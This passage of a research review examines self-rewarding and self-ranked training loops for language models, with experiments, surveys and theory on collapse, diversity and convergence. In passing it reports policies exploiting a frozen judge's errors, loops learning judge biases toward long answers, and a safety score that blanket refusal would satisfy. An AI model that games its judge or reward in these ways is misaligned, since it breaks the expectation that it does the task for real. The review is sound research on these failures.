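One compromise is to let the supervisor change slowly. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) starts with only topic names and has the model write questions, reasoning and answers. A teacher copy sees this material, and a student copy learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities without seeing it. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, so one bad batch has little immediate effect on the teacher. The method raised Gemma 4 E2B's MMLU accuracy by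 10.2 points. It uses no preference pairs, so it does not directly test the accounts of preference training, but it shows that self-generated data can produce large gains on a test with fixed answers.

The method also filters its questions in a way that resembles the consistency accounts. It keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and after rewording the question. A consistently wrong answer could still pass this filter. The method also drops questions if the student's answer always matches the generated one, because they would teach the student little.

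Freezing a judge does not guarantee stability either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with a separate fixed model choosing the better of two fresh responses. A larger model, trained on votes from Reddit readers, then compared the policies' stories to give the policies Elo ratings. One 4B policy peaked at 803 points and fell to 501 by the end of the run, presumably because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Three rounds with a frozen judge may be too few to reveal such a decline.

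### Diversity and transfer

Probability should gather on fewer responses both under sharpening and in loops with a consistent outside ranking. Wu and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied SAIL, found this with every training method they tested. They drew 50 solutions to each problem from Mistral-7B and measured variety in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, equations. All three kinds of variety declined over the iterations, among both correct and incorrect solutions. The labels came from known answers, so models can lose diversity even when they don't judge themselves.

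They also gave the first fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at the problems it had missed and later models had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. In the puzzle experiment, Gemma 3 4B's chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds, while its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Sharpening predicts that single-attempt accuracy will improve faster than the range of problems the model can solve. These results fit that prediction, but they fit just as well when an answer key supplies the labels, so they cannot show what the self-judge contributed.

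The two kinds of measurement can also disagree. A model may lose many ways of wording a solution while still solving the same problems within 32 attempts. A loop can also fail without an obvious loss of variety. In the R-Zero run, the policy's entropy and two measures of textual diversity fluctuated without tracking the drop in accuracy, so entropy collapse is an unlikely explanation for it.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on harder algebra problems from MATH. Repeated supervised training made transfer worse, as did alternating it with DPO, while repeated DPO improved overall accuracy. They argue that DPO's gain came at the expense of difficult problems, because the relative difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened. The widening alone doesn't show this, since the relative difference would also grow if accuracy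 rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest.

In the puzzle experiment, training on puzzles with two or three people did raise accuracy on puzzles with six to eight, from 10.3% to 17.5% with self-labels and to 21.4% with the answer key. The larger puzzles follow the same rules as the training set, so they require less transfer than going from GSM8K to algebra. Apart from how accurate the labels are, neither kind has an obvious advantage for transfer.

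### Win rates, length and related judges

The best-known results for self-ranked loops are win rates decided by an AI judge, which are hard to interpret when the judge and the training labels share a bias. Zhu and colleagues list preferences for long answers and for a model's own output among the known biases of AI judges, and a loop that learned such a bias could score better without writing better answers. Length may explain part of the gain in the founding experiment, and for DICE, GPT-4 models supplied both the original preference labels and the win rates. Exact-match tests such as the logic puzzles avoid this problem, and the gains on them are mostly modest.

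Using GPT-5 as an outside judge raises the same question, so Zhu and colleagues repeated one failing run with Qwen3Guard, a much smaller safety model, as the evaluator. The final quality of Qwen2.5-7B changed by at most one point. The choice of evaluator therefore does not explain that collapse, though they checked this with only one model and one dataset.

The safety score has another weakness. Two versions of the judging instructions, which keep the original criteria, require the model to refuse harmful requests but only require its responses to harmless questions to be ethical and contain nothing dangerous. A model that refused every question would pass, so a small rise in the score might mean that the model refuses more often. The general-knowledge results are harder to explain this way. Ordinary self-rewarding raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 62.4% to 69.6%.

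A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor predictor of how useful it will be in training. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often on pairs of human-written stories at every size, but the immediate judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. But a policy's stories change during training, and a judge's accuracy on human-written stories may no longer hold for them.

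Their own measurements have a related limit, because the policies, the judges and the reference model all come from the Qwen3 family. The reference model's verdicts matched reader votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody compared its verdicts on the trained policies' stories with those of human readers. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall.

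## Why the theory is scarce

Researchers often say that theory lags behind practice in this field. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* describes the theoretical foundation of iterative self-improvement with finite samples as limited, and Zeng and colleagues mention many unresolved theoretical challenges in alignment generally. Such remarks help justify the papers they appear in, so they are weak evidence on their own.

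### Counting the papers

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them into five families. The smallest, "foundations, limits and safety", has 60 papers (4.8%), compared with 340 on training methods and 318 on self-evaluation.

Chen and colleagues warn that these proportions partly reflect how they sampled the papers. They first searched for seven topics, one of which was the theory and safety of recursive self-improvement, and kept 871 papers. They then added 379 on self-evaluation, training during deployment and self-play without outside data, which probably lowered the share of theory. But even if all 60 papers came from the first stage, they would make up only 6.9% of it. Most first-stage papers were assigned to a family based on the search topic that found them. Keyword rules moved only 89 of them to another family,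 and one person handled the classification and corrections.

The family includes work on economics and governance as well as theory. Of the papers the survey discusses in this family, only the one by Fu and colleagues proves guarantees for self-rewarding language models. The survey also discusses Tomihari and Sato's analysis of power distributions under training methods, so the other families probably contain some theory.

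Formal accounts of training on a model's own output are no longer rare, with at least sixteen published since December 2024. In eight of them, the signal comes from the model itself (Huang et al., Song et al., Sun et al., Mohri et al., Qiu et al., Ding, Tomihari and Sato, and Fu et al.). In the other eight, it comes from outside, for example from users, demonstrations or a checker. The count is not exhaustive, but sixteen is still few compared with the hundreds of training papers in the survey.

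What is missing is more specific than "theory". No published result seems to cover a loop with all four of these features:

- The model judges its own responses through a prompt.
- The policy is a neural network whose internal features change during training.
- Training runs for many rounds.
- The guarantee concerns quality by a standard from outside the model.

| Account | What ranks or selects responses | Does the judge change? | Policy class | What it establishes | By whose standard |
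|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Starting model's log-probability | No | Finite class containing a sharpened policy | One round concentrates on the most likely response | Starting model |
| Fu and colleagues | Current policy's log-probability | Yes | Finite class or linear softmax | Confidence in the top response, given limits on every round | The policy itself |
| Song and colleagues | The model's own verdict, which may be prompted | Single round | Any | Exact training raises quality by the measured gap | Known answers |
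| Sun and colleagues | Prompted score, then log-probability | Yes | None specified | No guarantee; fitted curves level off | The policy's uncertainty |
| Ding | Majority vote | Yes | Two answers per problem, one shared parameter | Approximate number of problems at which training collapses | Starting preferences |
| Qiu and colleagues | Joint probability of answers | No | Any distribution over answer sets | Accuracy bound for a learner that also has labels | Outside labels |
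| Mohri and colleagues | Agreement between equivalent prompts | No | Convex set of consistent models | One projection moves closer to the ideal model | An ideal model, assumed consistent |
| Chen, He and colleagues | Outside preferences | No | Unrestricted, exact updates | Conditions for convergence, cycles and collapse | Outside judge |
| Wei, Xie and colleagues | Users whose taste drifts | Yes | Unrestricted | Conditions for takeover by one item or for a single end point | The users' changing taste |
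| SPIN | Demonstrations always win | No | Contains the demonstrators' distribution | The loop stops only at that distribution | Demonstrators |
| Wu and colleagues | Outside preference labels | No | Log-linear, bounded parameters | Training reaches the global optimum | A penalised objective |
| *A Task-centric Theory* | Outside reward check | No | Autoregressive language model | Finite-sample bounds on expected reward | The checker |

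Only two of the analyses in the table allow a prompted judge. Song and colleagues relate the judge's verdicts to quality by an outside standard, but only for one round and on tasks with known answers. Sun and colleagues follow training for many epochs, but their equations describe how uncertainty changes rather than quality. Every analysis in the table that guarantees quality by an outside standard over many rounds also takes its rankings from an outside source.

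### An objective that moves with the policy

One explanation for the scarcity is that most convergence proofs need a fixed objective. In a self-ranked loop, the responses, the reference policy and the judge all change with the same parameters.

Wu and colleagues point out that this invalidates the performance difference lemma, a standard tool that expresses one policy's gain over another under the same reward. If the reward itself changes from r_π to r_π′, the total gain has two parts:

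$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\pi}] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\pi}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_{\pi'}-r_{\pi}]$$

If a policy gives Sydney 50%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 20%, sharpening it once with β = 1 raises its average self-reward by 0.18. Of this, 0.12 is a gain under the old reward, and the other 0.06 comes from the change in the reward. The lemma covers only the first part. When the reward is log-probability, the second part equals KL(π′‖π), which is never negative, so any change to the policy, in any direction, adds to the self-reward through this part.

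An objective is hard to analyse even when only part of it changes with the policy. In SAIL, the labels come from outside and the reference stays fixed, so only the sampled responses change. Even so, Wu and colleagues can guarantee that the original objective is strongly concave (shaped like a single hill) only while β times the distance from the starting parameters stays below about 0.174. Given their limit on the features, the implicit reward gap of any pair is then below 0.35, so the policy's implied preference between two responses can't be stronger than about 59% to 41%. They extend the guarantee by adding a penalty, but it must be strong enough to outweigh the unfavourable curvature, and a stronger penalty also holds the policy closer to the penalty's reference.

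A separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy generated its data, even with unlimited data, so the model has to be relearned in every round.

### Performative prediction

The best objection to this explanation is that *performative prediction* already offers a theory of changing data. It studies models that change the data on which they are later retrained. For instance, a lender's predictions of default can change how borrowers behave. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeated process in which an institution trains a model and the data then shift in response.

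Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using parameters θ, and let ℓ be the training loss. A *performatively stable point* is a model that is already optimal for the data it produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A self-ranked loop fits this definition if each data point z contains the two responses, the label and the reference policy's log-probabilities. The loss function then stays fixed, and only the data distribution D(θ) changes with the policy.

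The classic convergence theorem, which Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, also use, compares two models before and after retraining. The distance between them is multiplied by at most

$$\frac{sL}{m}$$

Retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start if the ratio sL/m is below 1. Here s is how far the data shift when the parameters move by one unit, L limits how quickly the loss gradient changes, and m is the loss's minimum curvature.

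No proof can show that pure sharpening reaches the same policy from every starting model, because it has more than one fixed point. Always answering "Canberra" is one, and always answering "Sydney" is another. With two possible responses and β = 1, each exact round doubles a policy's log-odds, so the difference in log-odds between any two different policies also doubles.

For loops that refit the reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that the condition for convergence generally fails under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, because a small change in the reward can change the optimal policy a lot. For the exact penalised optimum, the size of that change depends on the penalty strength, β. If one of two equally likely responses gains 0.1 in reward, its probability rises to 52.5% with β = 1, but to 99.995% with β = 0.01. A strong enough penalty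 might therefore restore convergence.

Other work drops the requirement that the data respond smoothly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives algorithms for finding stable points without it. Earlier work had found stable mixtures. A mixture draws a model at random from a set, and it is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the resulting data. However, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when rewards depend on the policy, repeated retraining aims at a stable policy that can be suboptimal.

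The closest application to language models is still far from preference training. Gao and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-1.5B frozen and trained a small router with five input features to choose between a fast and a slow way of answering. The best of five answers, judged by a fixed score for correctness minus a small penalty for length, determined the next training label. The average score rose from 0.483 at the start to 0.500 at the stable point. A small change in the router shrank to less than a tenth of its size in the next round, so the feedback was weak.

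The statistical method may be more useful than this example. It calculates how sampling errors in one round carry over into the next. In a simulation with strong feedback, 95% intervals that ignored this carryover contained the true value 89% of the time. Many experiments on self-ranked loops report single runs. If someone extended the method to neural networks, it could show how much of a difference between rounds is noise.

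### What an outside signal changes

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can recover from a bad start even under strong feedback, provided that part of the target doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the average outcome is a f* + b f_t, where f* is the *stable signal*, f_t is the current prediction, and a and b are their strengths. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty δ on large predictions gives

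$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

For positive b, this converges to a multiple of f* whenever b < 1 + δ.

In this example, +1 stands for Canberra and −1 for Sydney, and f* = 1. The prediction starts at −1, which is wrong, and the feedback is twenty times as strong as the signal (a = 0.1, b = 2, δ = 2). The next predictions are −0.63, −0.39, −0.23, −0.12, −0.04 and then just above zero, and they converge to +0.1. Without the signal (a = 0), the prediction shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. Regularisation can keep a closed loop stable, but only a signal that the model does not control can change the sign of its prediction.

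Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. In this model, each change in the prediction is b/(1 + δ) times the previous one, so two retraining rounds are enough to calculate b. The results assume unlimited data and an average outcome that depends linearly on the prediction. A prompted judge may not respond linearly, though a frozen judge or replayed human labels could serve as f*.

### Quality needs an assumption

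A second explanation is that quality cannot be defined inside a closed loop. The update rule does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so a theorem about quality must assume some link between the self-reward and quality. Pretraining creates that link, so a theory of the loop alone cannot derive it, even in principle.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a position paper by Tom Schaul that states the assumption openly. It argues that a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and aligned with the target, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. The survey also reports that self-improvement tends to be stronger when the feedback signal is more reliable, with the model's own confidence the least reliable signal and formal proof checkers the most. It presents this as a qualitative pattern and gives no measurement.

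The best reply is that theorems can be conditional, and that researchers can test the condition. Let R_t be the judge's acceptance rate for good responses in round t divided by its rate for bad ones. Exact training on the accepted responses multiplies the odds of a good response by R_t, so after T rounds

$$\text{odds}_T = \text{odds}_0 \times R_1 R_2 \cdots R_T$$

A theory of self-judging therefore has to predict how R changes when training a model to write also changes the weights it judges with. In the logic-puzzle experiment, one round of training on self-generated labels raised R for Gemma 3 4B from about 1.2 to 3.4. In the experiments with damaged labels, the judge got worse instead. No current account derives either change from the training step, and doing so is probably the most useful work that remains. Assuming that R stays above 1 would repeat the weakness of Fu and colleagues'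 theorem, which assumes that confidence never falls too low.

### Generalisation across prompts

Exact updates treat every prompt separately, so they leave out how training on one prompt changes responses to others, an effect that may produce much of the gain. DICE outperformed further DPO training on the original pairs, although exact theory predicts no advantage. The collapse Ding describes also depends on a parameter that many problems share.

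Some theorems do allow shared parameters. Wu and colleagues study log-linear policies, so training on one prompt affects others with similar features. They defend this assumption by noting that it describes training only a network's last layer, which earlier studies found stable and sometimes as good as full fine-tuning. But the features stay fixed, so the theorems don't explain how features are learned. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes the same limit for very wide networks, where a theorem may explain only convergence.

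Wu and colleagues also assume a lower limit on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the parameters. With two responses and one parameter, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first response. That product falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to about 0.01 at p = 99%. A useful lower limit therefore excludes policies close to entropy collapse, one of the outcomes that a theory of these loops should predict.

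Gradient-level learning dynamics could help here. A small training step in direction g, with learning rate α, changes the log-probability of any other response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by about

$$\Delta \log\pi(\bar y\mid\bar x) \approx \alpha\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi(\bar y\mid\bar x),\; g\big\rangle$$

A prompted verdict is also a response, so the same formula shows how training the model to write affects its judging if x̄ is a judging prompt and ȳ is the word "yes". Averaging this effect over good and bad responses would give a first estimate of the change in R. Zhu and colleagues in effect made these inner products smaller when they removed the parts of an update that would alter the model's verdicts.

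So far, researchers have mostly used such tools to study DPO's squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reduces it by making rejected responses more probable before DPO begins. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimiser that avoids sharp curvature. Nothing in principle rules out applying this approach to a whole loop, but it would be hard because one would have to follow the inner products over thousands of steps while the features change.

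### Corrections outside the theorems

Practical recipes also use length penalties, replayed data, filters and early stopping, which few theorems include even though they can determine the result. For example, the length penalty accounted for most of DICE's first-round gain, and early stopping kept SPIN from the swings that exact updates would produce.

The number of rounds is another such choice. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total amount of training data constant and found that more rounds with less data in each gave better peak performance and more stable training, although iteration also made the models exploit length more. The bound of Fu and colleagues offers little guidance on how many rounds to use. If we divide 10,000 pairs equally among the rounds in the earlier example with c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100, the bound is 4% lower with two rounds than with one, but 58% higher with ten. This doesn't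 contradict *AIPO*, because an upper bound need not follow actual performance.

The theory could include many corrections without new ideas. A length penalty adds a known term to the reward, and analyses of outside-ranked loops already include replayed data. Choices researchers make after seeing benchmark scores are harder to model because they bring in outside information. Picking the best of 16 settings can add at most 4 bits, but one bit is enough to choose between a run that ends at Canberra and one that ends at Sydney.

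### Where researchers put their effort

Perhaps theorists lost interest in self-judging when rewards that a program can check worked well in mathematics and programming, but nobody seems to have measured such a shift. Chen and colleagues suggest that checkers that are easy to run attract research in general because they make experiments fast and publishable, and they report that papers on self-correction without outside feedback have become rare. However, half of the sixteen formal accounts above still concern signals from the model itself.

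The survey offers other hypotheses, which it labels untested. One is that neither benchmarks nor product plans reward theory. Another is that fewer papers appear where research costs more, but this can't explain a shortage of theory, since proofs don't require a computing cluster.

The field's youth may explain the scarcity better than any of these reasons. About 74% of the surveyed papers date from 2026. Fu and colleagues published what they describe as the first rigorous guarantee for self-rewarding models two years after the founding experiment. Even the theory of a single round with human labels is still being revised. DPO dates from 2023, but Yang and colleagues were still arguing in 2026 about when it matches RLHF, and only half of their theorem seems to hold.
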